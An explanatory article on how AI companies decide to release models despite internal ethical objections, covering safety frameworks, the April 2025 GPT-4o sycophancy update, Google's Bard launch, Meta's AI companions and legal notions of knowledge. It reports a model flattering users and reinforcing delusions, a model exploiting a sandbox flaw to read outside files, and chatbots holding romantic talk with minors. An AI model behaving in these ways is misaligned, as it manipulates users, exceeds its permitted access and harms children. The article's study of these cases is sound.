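# When AI company leaders go ahead despite known ethical concerns: decisions, risk tolerance and accountability

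## How AI companies decide to release a model, and who can object

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release new versions of their large general-purpose AI models to the public, often several times a year. Before a release, staff and outside testers look for ways the model could do harm. Some may raise an ethical objection, meaning a concern, stated before or during the decision, that the system or its use would wrong or endanger people. Senior leaders then decide whether to release the model. Journalists, former employees and plaintiffs have accused leaders of going ahead despite serious objections, and companies have occasionally admitted it. Outsiders find these accusations hard to judge, partly because many people in a company know something about a model's faults but very few can stop its release.

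### The people who take part

The chief executive usually makes the final decision on a launch. Product leads are responsible for what customers get and when, so a late launch has a measurable downside for them. Safety teams test models for dangerous abilities and build defences against misuse. At OpenAI, the research leads for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risk and for AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain, according to a company statement in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Ethics and policy staff handle questions that tests of dangerous abilities don't cover, such as fairness, privacy and consent. The names for this work vary. OpenAI (2025), for example, described "platform safety" teams that write and enforce the rules on what customers may do with a model.

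A company's board of directors can replace the chief executive and, at some companies, reverse a release decision. Whoever chooses the directors has the final say over both the board and the chief executive. That may be founders whose shares carry extra votes, or a parent company. At OpenAI in 2024, it was a nonprofit foundation, according to Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*.

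### One model, from training to monitoring

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024. The release is a useful example because both the company and reporters with sources inside it have described the process. Other companies follow similar stages. For example, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also covers training, external testing and then monitoring after launch.

Training comes first, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how it works for ChatGPT models. Researchers take a base model and tune it on ideal answers written by people or existing models. Then they run reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, a set of reward signals scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Whoever picks the signals and their weights is making ethical choices, because accuracy, safety and whether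 users like an answer all affect the score. These can conflict, since users sometimes reward a model for agreeing with them. In 2024, a "post-training" team under Barret Zoph did much of this tuning, within the research organisation overseen by the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. An objection at this stage would have gone to research managers, well before any release committee met.

OpenAI has since argued for earlier formal scrutiny. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also treats internal deployment as a separate stage, with its own tests and monitoring, between research in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and public release.

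Testing produces most of the evidence. Staff run the candidate model through automated test sets, and experienced model designers spend hours talking to it, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations check whether it helps with wrongdoing or gives bad answers on subjects such as suicide. Finally, a small number of users get the new version in an A/B test, which compares their ratings of it with ratings of the old one. Only some of these results could stop a launch. As of May 2025, OpenAI's blocking evaluations dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, while its tests for deception and hallucination (confident falsehood) were used more to track progress. The company then committed to treating such behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch too. Until a company does that, a tester worried about such behaviour has no failed test to point to and has to persuade someone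 to act on the concern.

Companies also decide how long testers get, and how OpenAI made that decision for GPT-4o is disputed. An unnamed source told Kahn and colleagues that teams had nine days for their safety assessments, worked more than 20 hours a day and pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for them before, over the objections of commercial teams, but the source said she told them this date could not change. The reporters' sources said this was because Google was due to present rival products on 14 May, the day after OpenAI's launch. OpenAI denied this account, saying that only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates and that GPT-4o had gone through a "deliberate and empirical safety process".

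Outside red-teamers, who attack a model on purpose to find its failures, also contribute. OpenAI reported in its entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more than 100 red-teamers from 29 countries had access to successive snapshots of GPT-4o over several months. This is consistent with the nine days, which, if the source is right, were the time the company's own teams had for their assessment. The red-teamers worked on versions at different stages of completion.

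Red-teamers supply evidence but have no vote. The company also decides how serious a finding is. When an outside partner saw the model Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it, Anthropic rated the incident as low severity and published it. Closer access may give outsiders a little more influence. In November 2026, OpenAI gave four research organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) a place inside the company to examine its safety work (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the internal messaging system (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Chief executive Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI replied that no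 standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Internal reviewers then compare the results with a safety framework, the company's published rules linking a model's dangerous abilities to required safeguards and release decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model rates "High" for biology once it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and OpenAI may not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A "Critical" rating also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI first rated a model Critical in September 2026, for Astra's cybersecurity abilities, according to its *Path to Astra*. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists laws that built on such frameworks, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and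 the EU AI Act. But the companies write the frameworks themselves and can change them. Anthropic overhauled its framework in February 2026, and by August OpenAI was revising its own, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

The next step is sign-off. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets out who does what more explicitly than the earlier version under which GPT-4o launched. Staff send a report on the model's abilities, and where needed one on its safeguards, to a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards too weak and propose other conditions. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members, decides whether to release the model and accepts whatever risk remains. That person may also decide without the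 group. OpenAI undertakes to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it does not list the decision-maker's name among the things it will disclose, which could make it harder to establish later what that person knew.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts draft a risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" then make the final decision on the report and on any plans for development or release. They share that decision and the internal criticism with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. A written objection should therefore normally reach people above the chief executive, but only after the decision. The reports come out every three to six months rather than with each launch, though a markedly more capable model gets a separate analysis at release.

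Public use of a model provides more evidence about its risks, so objections can arise after launch, when the company must decide whether to leave it running. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document on how the company complies with Californian and European law, lists automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press as sources of warnings, which response teams then investigate. A source told Kahn and colleagues that, after GPT-4o's release, a safety researcher found the model might rate "high" for persuasion, meaning its power to change people's minds. OpenAI had said it would not release a model with that rating. The company responded that the later tests had a methodological flaw and that its original "medium" rating was sound.

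### Three kinds of concern

Objections differ in who stands to be hurt, and companies handle them through different channels.

A chatbot might harm its users by encouraging a suicidal person, reinforcing a delusion or behaving badly with a child. These problems are often a matter of degree, and companies often respond with partial fixes. For example, Anthropic reported child-safety issues in its Mythos 5 generation of models, addressed most of them by changing the standing instructions its chatbot receives, and left the fixes in training for later releases.

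An AI product can wrong people who have never used it. The clearest example is the non-consensual sexual image, where a user uploads a photograph of a real person and the system makes them appear undressed. That person never accepted the terms of service and can't escape by closing an account. Because the user may be satisfied, A/B tests and thumbs-up ratings won't reveal the wrong and could even count in the feature's favour, so somebody has to raise it on the victim's behalf.

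Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large-scale harm, such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon or escaping human control. Companies set different thresholds for it, and OpenAI uses two. Its *Preparedness Framework* covers "severe harm", which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Its legal-compliance document includes risks of a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems.

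The most formal review, with thresholds and named approvers, applies to this last category. Both companies say they have other policies for lesser harms. Still, a leader could fully comply with a safety framework and dismiss a serious objection about users or third parties because the framework doesn't cover it. What a framework covers can also change. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion, the subject of the GPT-4o dispute, from its framework, saying it did not meet the definition of severe harm. The company now handles persuasion through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

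### What each kind of evidence can prove

Outsiders almost never see a release decision being made. They see the evidence it leaves behind, which varies widely in what it can prove about a leader's state of mind.

A company's admission is strong evidence for what it concedes, since companies rarely invent faults in themselves. OpenAI, for example, admitted that it launched an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users after some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. The admission shows that OpenAI received a warning and considered it, but not which executive heard it, because the statement uses "we" throughout. Companies also choose what to admit and how to word it.

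Internal documents filed in court are useful evidence because they were written before the dispute began. An email to an executive shows that a warning was sent, and a reply shows that the executive read it, but a slide deck in a shared folder shows neither. Even a clear warning doesn't prove that the danger was real. The lawyers on each side also choose which documents to file, so a message that would change how the others are understood may be missing.

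A witness who lies under oath risks prosecution, and the other side can usually ask questions. An executive who says "I knew" under oath gives about the most direct evidence of knowledge there is. Other witnesses can testify only about what they told the executive, or what they saw and heard. But memories fade, witnesses have their own interests, and a witness who answers "I don't recall" neither confirms nor denies the fact in question.

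A complaint is the document that opens a lawsuit. In it, the plaintiff states what they hope to prove, before the defendant has answered or a court has tested the claims. An allegation that a chief executive knew of a danger is therefore not proof that they did. Some complaints quote internal messages, which deserve more weight, although the plaintiff chose which passages to quote.

Press reports based on unnamed sources often cover decisions that no court has examined, but readers can't question the sources. Kahn and colleagues say that everyone they interviewed asked for anonymity, for fear of breaching nondisclosure clauses. One source told them that Altman insisted on releasing o1, a later OpenAI model, quickly, largely to impress investors, even though many teams thought it unready. In a statement that OpenAI provided, two members of its board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul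 Nakasone, replied that the release showed rigorous evaluation and that the company had delivered o1 safely. A colleague may well have seen Altman insist, but could usually only infer his motive unless he stated it.

More articles do not always mean more evidence. In August 2026 Constantin wrote that OpenAI had shut its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, relying on a *Financial Times* report. OpenAI denied it the next day, and Constantin's article now carries a note acknowledging that its publisher should have sought comment first. The *Financial Times* has not withdrawn its report. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for the work, but disagree about whether that amounts to disbanding the team.

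## What counts as overriding an ethical objection

Almost any model will worry somebody at the company that made it, and the company will usually release it anyway. If every such release counted as an override, the word would mean very little. People who accuse a leader of overriding an objection usually mean something narrower: the leader knew of a serious warning, could have acted on it, and went ahead regardless. That breaks down into five conditions:

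1. Somebody made a specific objection.
2. They made it before the decision.
3. It reached the person deciding.
4. That person could have stopped.
5. That person went ahead without resolving it.

All five conditions have to hold. It doesn't matter whether the objection later turns out to be right, since a leader can override a warning and get lucky, or release a harmful model that nobody had warned about. A leader might reasonably accept a small danger for a large benefit, but this still counts as an override, and the leader should be able to defend it.

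### What the conditions rule out

An objection is specific if it tells the decision-maker roughly who could be hurt and how. Before Google launched its chatbot Bard in March 2023, it asked employees to try it. One wrote that Bard's answers about scuba diving "would likely result in serious injury or death", according to *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers, and republished by Insurance Journal. Google could check that claim and try to fix the answers, whereas a general complaint that the company is moving too fast is much harder to act on.

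Evidence that a leader likes taking risks doesn't show that the leader overrode a specific objection. In March 2023 Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote in an email that stopping to worry about fixable problems would be an "absolutely fatal error". The email is quoted in *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times report republished by Communications Today. It is striking evidence of Schillace's attitude, but in the quoted lines he isn't responding to any particular warning, and Microsoft had already launched its Bing chatbot the month before.

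A decision overrides an ethical objection only if the objection was raised before the decision was made. After the Bing launch, Microsoft's ethics team recorded worries that users could become dependent on the chatbot or mistake it for a human. Those worries came too late for the launch to count as an override. The same is true of the tests that led an OpenAI researcher to think GPT-4o might be too persuasive, because they took place after its release in 2024. But keeping a product running is also a decision, and a warning raised after the launch may still come before that one. Anyone alleging an override therefore needs to say which decision they mean.

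Leaders also can't override an objection they never heard. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, testified that the company's board learned of ChatGPT's launch through social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. If so, the directors didn't override any objection to that launch, whatever their formal powers. The Bing case is hard to judge for the same reason. Months before Bing's launch, ethicists and other employees at Microsoft gave fairly specific warnings in several documents that the technology could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and degrade critical thinking, but the reporters don't say which leaders read them.

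The power to stop means being able to halt this release, even if doing so would have serious consequences. A tester who reports a warning to managers and then goes back to work hasn't overridden it. A chief executive who ignores the same warning because a rival is about to launch has overridden it, because the release could have been delayed, though that would have cost the company money.

The last condition causes the most trouble because leaders and objectors will often disagree about whether the objection was resolved. A safeguard can resolve an objection if it reduces the danger. At Microsoft, some staff argued that putting a chatbot into a search engine was a particularly bad idea because the chatbot sometimes made things up. Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, said Microsoft had made the chatbot more accurate by linking it to Bing's search results. That addresses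 the problem staff had raised, but whether it resolved their objection depends on how many false answers were left and whether anybody checked before the launch.

A leader who looks into a warning and honestly concludes that the objector is mistaken hasn't overridden the objection, even if the leader turns out to be wrong. Any leader can claim this afterwards, so the leader's word isn't enough. But requiring the objector to agree would let one stubborn critic turn any launch into an override. It seems fairer to ask whether somebody examined the specific danger at the time, and whether the leader's reasons, if true, would make that danger smaller. "The test behind this warning was flawed" is such a reason. "Our competitor launches on Tuesday" may be a good reason to launch, but it doesn't reduce the danger.

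### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users is a hard case because the warning was so vague. The update combined several changes that had each looked good alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later concluded that together the changes had weakened the main signal holding back sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people and agree with them to win their approval. The new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

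Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which describes how the company chose this version. Engineers built many candidates and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred one known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought it felt off.

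By its own account, OpenAI considered whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and went ahead because the users who had tried it liked it. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday night it was changing the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a full withdrawal, which took about a day. On 2 May it described the launch as "the wrong call".

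A tester who says only that a model "felt slightly off" probably hasn't raised an ethical objection, because the tester hasn't claimed that the model would wrong or endanger anyone. According to OpenAI, some of the testers were more concerned about tone and style. A leader who hears only this remark can't tell whether the problem is a safety risk or an irritating turn of phrase. If such remarks counted as objections, a great many launches would count as overrides.

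There is a decent argument that a tester's concern should count as an ethical objection even without a precise forecast of harm. OpenAI has experts talk to its models because they may notice problems that don't show up in its metrics, and their first sign of a problem may well be a feeling. Requiring a precise forecast would discard their earliest warnings and reward a company for discouraging its testers from spelling out their concerns. OpenAI seems to have accepted part of this argument, since it has promised to block launches based on such impressions even when the A/B tests look good.

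But the argument mainly shows that a leader should ask the testers what they mean. If a tester answers that the model flatters people and might reinforce someone's delusion, the objection becomes specific, and going ahead without addressing it would override it. A leader who never asks is at fault for carelessness rather than for overriding an objection.

The testers may have raised sycophancy more explicitly than OpenAI acknowledges. The company said that its hands-on testing had not "explicitly flagged" the problem, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, to discuss sycophancy in HH. The team thought the model was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users excessively. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion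 never made it into the formal test results. Anyone who read the discussion would have recognised the problem, because, as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) points out, OpenAI's published rules for its models already included the instruction "don't be sycophantic".

Nobody has shown that the person who approved the launch read that channel. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't say that he made the final decision, and OpenAI hasn't named anyone in its account. In the Georgetown Law brief, four former US government technologists asked what the company had known about sycophancy beforehand and who was accountable for authorising the release. Some answers may come from the 42 state attorneys general who subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026. They demanded records on sycophancy, among other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces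 42-State Probe* (2026).

If the decision-maker did know of the objection, the good A/B test results wouldn't have resolved it, because people tend to like flattery and a flattering model should do well in a test of what people like. OpenAI has since conceded that these tests lacked the right signals to detect the problem. The launch was probably an override if the employees are right and the decision-maker read the channel. If OpenAI is right, the company made a bad decision after an unclear warning. Its admission doesn't settle whether the launch was an override, because a leader can make a wrong decision without overriding anyone.

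OpenAI's next decision arguably deserves more scrutiny than the launch. It replaced HH with GG, the version from late March, which it described as giving "more balanced responses". But Sam Altman, the chief executive, had posted on X that the last couple of updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding by going back any further. HH had been fully live for only a few days, but GG became the default again for hundreds of millions of people, and OpenAI didn't introduce a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August.

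Here the chief executive knew about the fault. In March he had also received strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and he had asked colleagues to look into them. By 2 May OpenAI was writing publicly that sycophantic behaviour could raise safety concerns, including about mental health. Yet Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention no one inside the company who objected to bringing GG back, and calling a chatbot annoying is not the same as warning that it endangers people. Without an objection, there was no override. Leaving a known fault in place could still be just as serious, but the definition covers only one kind of bad decision.

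### Google's launch of Bard in March 2023

The objections to Bard were clear enough, but it's hard to say who decided to release it. Google has since renamed the chatbot Gemini and disbanded the Responsible Innovation group that reviewed it.

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 alarmed Google's leaders, who declared a "code red". Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told a council of research and safety executives that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was pushing hard to release the company's AI. Jen Gennai, who ran the Responsible Innovation group, attended the meeting, and the New York Times reviewed a recording of her describing it to her staff. By her account, Walker said "This is the company priority" and "Let's get in line", though he also asked the executives for their concerns, and some said they would maintain safety standards. That December, according to Insurance Journal,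 Gennai told her group that a score of 80 or 85 percent on fairness might be enough for a launch, but child safety still required 100 percent.

In February an employee wrote in an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message. The next month, two reviewers on Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation in which they recommended blocking the release. Two people familiar with the process told the New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks.

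Gennai disputes this. She said that Bard was an experiment, so the reviewers weren't supposed to say whether it should proceed. She also said that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and "actually added more risks and harms". She told Bloomberg that the decision wasn't hers alone. She had passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders in product, research and business, who "determined it was appropriate to move forward for a limited experimental launch" with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

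An anonymous former employee later gave a similar account of the editing in Fox Business' *Former Google employee*. Google responded that these were "old claims" that reflected one person's view and misrepresented how it launches AI products. The account adds little corroboration, because the same person may have spoken to the earlier reporters.

If Gennai is right, the senior leaders made the decision knowing the risks. They may not have known that two reviewers wanted to stop the launch. That would matter somewhat, since a list of risks looks more alarming when the people who wrote it recommend against release. But the leaders would still have had the substance of the objection.

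On this version of events, whether Google's leaders overrode the objection depends on the safeguards. Restricting the launch meant that fewer people would see Bard's mistakes, and Google said it restricted the launch because of the internal debate, which suggests that the objectors had some effect. The guardrails are harder to assess. The reviewers already knew that Bard had safeguards and still thought it unready, and neither newspaper reports a test showing that the improved guardrails fixed the dangerous answers. A disclaimer does little to protect a diver who follows Bard's advice. The leaders would therefore have addressed the objection only in part. To call that an override, one would have to show that they knew a serious danger remained.

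By the two unnamed people's account, nobody meets all five conditions, even though Google released Bard after its own reviewers had tried to block it. The reviewers thought Bard was dangerous but couldn't stop the release. Gennai knew how dangerous they thought it was, but says the final decision belonged to others. The senior leaders could have stopped the release, but they received a softened version of the warning.

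It seems better to treat the editing as a decision in its own right than to add together what everyone at Google knew and say that the company overrode the objection. Combining everyone's knowledge would stop companies from avoiding overrides simply by keeping bad news from the top, but it would also blame senior leaders for ignoring a recommendation that somebody else had removed. If the two people are correct, Gennai could have sent the recommendation up as written and chose not to. She would then be responsible for what the leaders didn't hear, and they would be responsible for how hard they had tried to find out.

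Pichai's role is even less clear. Pressing for AI releases in general is different from approving Bard despite a specific warning, and neither newspaper reports that he saw the reviewers' evaluation.

### Ethics washing and ethics suppression

An override is one decision by a particular person. Critics of AI companies often make a broader complaint, usually called ethics washing, that a company's ethical commitments are mostly for show. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, writes that people in technology policy increasingly identify the word "ethics" with companies' self-regulation and "shallow appearances of ethical behavior". *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, describes ethics washing as treating ethics as "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint".

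A critic can make this charge by comparing a company's published principles with its conduct, without finding an employee who objected. A leader may also override an objection at a company that usually takes ethics seriously. Bietti also warns of an opposite error, "ethics bashing", in which critics trivialise ethics and moral philosophy. Critics of an override can make a similar error, since even a proven override doesn't show that the company's whole ethics programme was a sham.

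People with power may ignore even a sincere ethics programme. In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), Victor Frimpong of SBS Swiss Business School uses the term "ethics suppression" for cases where ethical review exists formally but has little effect on decisions. Frimpong compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and proposed five mechanisms that could produce it. Ethics teams may be able to advise but not challenge decisions. Shorter development cycles may leave them too little time. Leaders may put speed and technical progress first. Responsibility may be spread so widely among engineers, lawyers, policy staff and others that no one clearly answers for the outcome. A company may also advertise its ethical commitments while giving the people who uphold them no real authority.

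All four companies had visible ethics structures, and Frimpong found no sign that any of them had openly rejected ethics. He concluded that suppression was "primarily structural rather than explicit", meaning it came mainly from incentives, deadlines and lines of authority. At Google, he thought, oversight was spread across too many units to settle disputes. At OpenAI, pressure to deploy quickly left less room for caution or dissent. Meta tended to address problems after deployment instead of during development. Conflict at Microsoft was less visible, but he took the company as evidence that even mature procedures come under strain.

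The mechanisms are plausible, and reporting on Bard and Bing includes examples of several. Two Google employees told Bloomberg in 2023 that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except in areas such as biometrics and children. There was also more evidence about Microsoft than Frimpong found. Five current and former employees told the New York Times that the company didn't consistently enforce its responsible-AI guidelines. Microsoft moved most of one large ethics team to other groups in October 2022 and laid off the rest the following March, though Communications Today also quotes Crampton's reply that hundreds of employees were still working on ethics.

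As evidence, though, the study is fairly weak. Frimpong did all the coding himself and relied on public, secondary sources, with no interviews or internal records. He acknowledges these limits. He chose four companies that had documented controversies and faced strong competition, so the study can't show how common such trouble is. It has no comparison company under less pressure, which makes it hard to know whether competition was the cause. His last mechanism, visible ethics without authority, is close to the definition of suppression, so it does little to explain it. He also supports a claim about restructuring in Google's Responsible Innovation teams with a 2019 article about a different body, an external ethics board that Google had scrapped.

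The finding that suppression was structural needs particular care because Frimpong worked from public documents. A leader who explicitly overrules a warning will probably do it in a meeting or a private message, so the public documents might have looked much the same whether such overrides were rare or common.

Suppressing objections could make overrides rarer. Ethics employees at Google told Bloomberg in 2023 that speaking up had become futile. Staff who believe this may stop objecting, which leaves their leaders with nothing to override. A company may therefore have no known overrides because its staff have given up, rather than because its leaders listen.

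## What it means for leaders to have known

Leaders accused of ignoring a warning often answer that nobody told them, that the warning they heard was milder, or that no one understood the problem at the time. If any of these is true, the decision probably wasn't an override. But "they knew" can mean several things, and a charge may be right under one meaning but not another.

### Four kinds of knowledge

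Suppose a tester reports that a chatbot sends sexual messages to children, and the company launches it anyway.

The chief executive had actual knowledge of the problem if she was aware of it when she approved the launch. In practice, the term covers what somebody can show she was aware of, for example from her reply to an email or her testimony. The details she was aware of also matter. If a colleague told her only that some testers were worried about teenagers, she knew that a concern existed but not what the chatbot was doing.

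She had constructive knowledge if the law treats her as knowing because she should have found out. For example, the report might have been among the launch papers that she had a duty to read, and she signed without opening them. Constructive knowledge is a judgement about her duties, so it can show that she failed at her job, but not that she knowingly exposed children to a danger.

Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact one suspects. For example, a chief executive hears that a tester has found something bad and tells her staff not to send her the report. The US Supreme Court set out a test for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent dispute over a deep fryer. A manufacturer had copied a rival's fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patent problems without mentioning the copying. The Court held that people are wilfully blind if they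 believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it, and it treated such people as if they had known. Carelessness alone doesn't meet this test.

Finally, knowledge may be scattered among staff so that no leader has it. One team might know that the chatbot turns sexual in long conversations and another that many of its heaviest users are 14, but nobody puts the two facts together. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let a jury add up what a bank's employees knew to decide what the bank knew. That may be a reasonable way to treat a company, but, as with Google's launch of Bard, it doesn't show what any one leader knew.

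Only actual knowledge fits the definition of an override. Wilful blindness comes close, and a leader who arranges not to see a warning is probably as much to blame as one who reads it and goes ahead. If a leader had only constructive knowledge, or the knowledge was scattered across the company, the leader can fairly be criticized for running the company badly. That failure can be very serious, but it calls for a different remedy. Better reporting might have helped a leader who didn't know, whereas stopping a leader who knew would require somebody else to have the power to block the release.

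### Choosing not to find out

Ordinary people, not just guilty executives, choose wilful blindness in laboratory experiments, even when only a dollar is at stake. *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) is the standard demonstration.

Each participant chose between two options, A and B, which set the payments for the participant and an anonymous stranger. In the basic version, A paid the participant $6 and the stranger $1, while B paid them $5 each. Of 19 participants, 14 (74 percent) picked B, giving up $1 so that the stranger would get $4 more.

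In another version, the choosers could still see that A would pay them $6 and B would pay them $5, but the computer hid what the stranger would get. The stranger's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or reversed, with $5 under A and $1 under B. If they were reversed, A was better for both people. The choosers could find out by clicking a button, which was free.

Of 32 choosers, 14 (44 percent) didn't click to reveal the hidden payments. For 16 of the 32, those payments were the same as in the basic version, but only six (38 percent) picked B, the fair option, about half the share who chose it in the basic version. Someone who wanted the stranger to do well would have clicked. Many participants seem instead to have wanted to avoid knowingly hurting the stranger, and not looking let them do that without giving up a dollar.

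The researchers also tried a version with two choosers, in which the stranger lost out only if both picked A. About two-thirds of the choosers picked A. Sharing the decision seems to have made people less scrupulous too, even though either chooser could have protected the stranger by not picking A.

These groups were small, and some people may have skipped the button out of laziness, but later work supports the main result. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu and colleagues, 2023) pooled 22 research reports with about 6,500 participants and found that 40 percent avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. When people could avoid this information, altruistic choices were about 16 percentage points less common than when they were given it. That drop is well under half the one in the original experiment.

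It's hard to say how far this carries over to a chief executive. She has more to lose if the harm comes out, which gives her a reason to look, but she also knows that a court may one day read her inbox. She rarely has a simple choice like the button in the experiment, because her staff decide what to bring her and may guess what she would rather not hear. The experiment shows that the temptation not to look is common, but it can't show that a particular executive gave in to it.

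### Meta's AI companions, early 2024

In early 2024, Meta released AI companions, which are chatbots that play a character and can act as a user's friend or romantic partner. The best evidence of what Meta's leaders knew comes from internal emails and messages that New Mexico's attorney general, Raul Torrez, obtained for a child safety lawsuit. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) described them after the court filing became public that January. Employees wrote them while Meta was making the decisions, but the state chose which ones to file.

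In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic companions portrayed as under 18. He wrote that he didn't think making and marketing such a product was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block it because "it sexualizes minors".

In February an employee, whose name is redacted in the filing, relayed the views of the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. According to this message, he believed that companions shouldn't have sexually "explicit" conversations with at least the younger teenagers, and that adults shouldn't be able to use companions portrayed as minors for romance. According to a meeting summary dated 20 February, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed", to frame its approach around "general principles of choice and non-censorship", and to let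 adults have "racier conversation on topics like sex".

In March two employees exchanged messages about parental controls. One wrote that staff had pushed hard for a way to turn the AI off, but that "GenAI leadership pushed back stating Mark decision". According to the messages, colleagues were working on romance chatbots that under-18s would be allowed to use. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, thought the company's approach was unwise. In an email that Reuters doesn't date, he worried that sexual interactions might become the main thing teenagers used the companions for.

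Torrez says in his filing that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its safety staff's recommendations. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused him of cherry-picking documents to paint a "flawed and inaccurate picture". Stone said even those documents show that Zuckerberg ordered staff to keep explicit companions away from younger users and to stop adults from making romantic companions portrayed as minors.

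Meta has the stronger argument about the objection that Sinha and Davis raised. According to the February message, Zuckerberg agreed with them. The line about racier conversation, which sounds damning in a story about children, refers to adults.

Meta's reply is weaker on teenagers who use the companions themselves. A ban on explicit conversations with "at least" the younger teens might not protect a 17-year-old, and it would still allow romantic talk that isn't explicit. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's written guidelines for its chatbots allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said the passage was an error and it was changing its policies. But Zuckerberg's reported instruction, read literally, wouldn't have ruled out much of what the passage allowed.

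Parental controls are the most plausible candidate for an override, because staff asked for a specific safeguard and somebody refused it. But the evidence that Zuckerberg refused it is third-hand. He would have told the leaders of the generative AI group, who told the employee, who summarized it for a colleague as "Mark decision." Managers sometimes invoke the boss to end an argument. In Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*, Meta said it had announced new parental tools in October 2025 and had since paused teenagers' access to its AI characters until they were ready. Meta didn't say in that statement whether Zuckerberg had rejected such controls in 2024.

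Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents that the filing cites. This proves little either way, because when an executive makes decisions in meetings, other people write the notes, and a missing document might show that he had a good reason. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that he wanted looser limits on the chatbots. Engadget noted that Meta denied overlooking protections for children and teenagers, but that doesn't quite deny that he wanted looser limits.

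### xAI's Grok, 2025 to January 2026

The evidence is weaker for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Users can also ask it on X, the social network Musk owns, to alter a photograph that someone else has posted. Most of what outsiders know about xAI's internal warnings comes from unnamed employees who spoke to reporters, though Musk's public posts provide some evidence about the later events.

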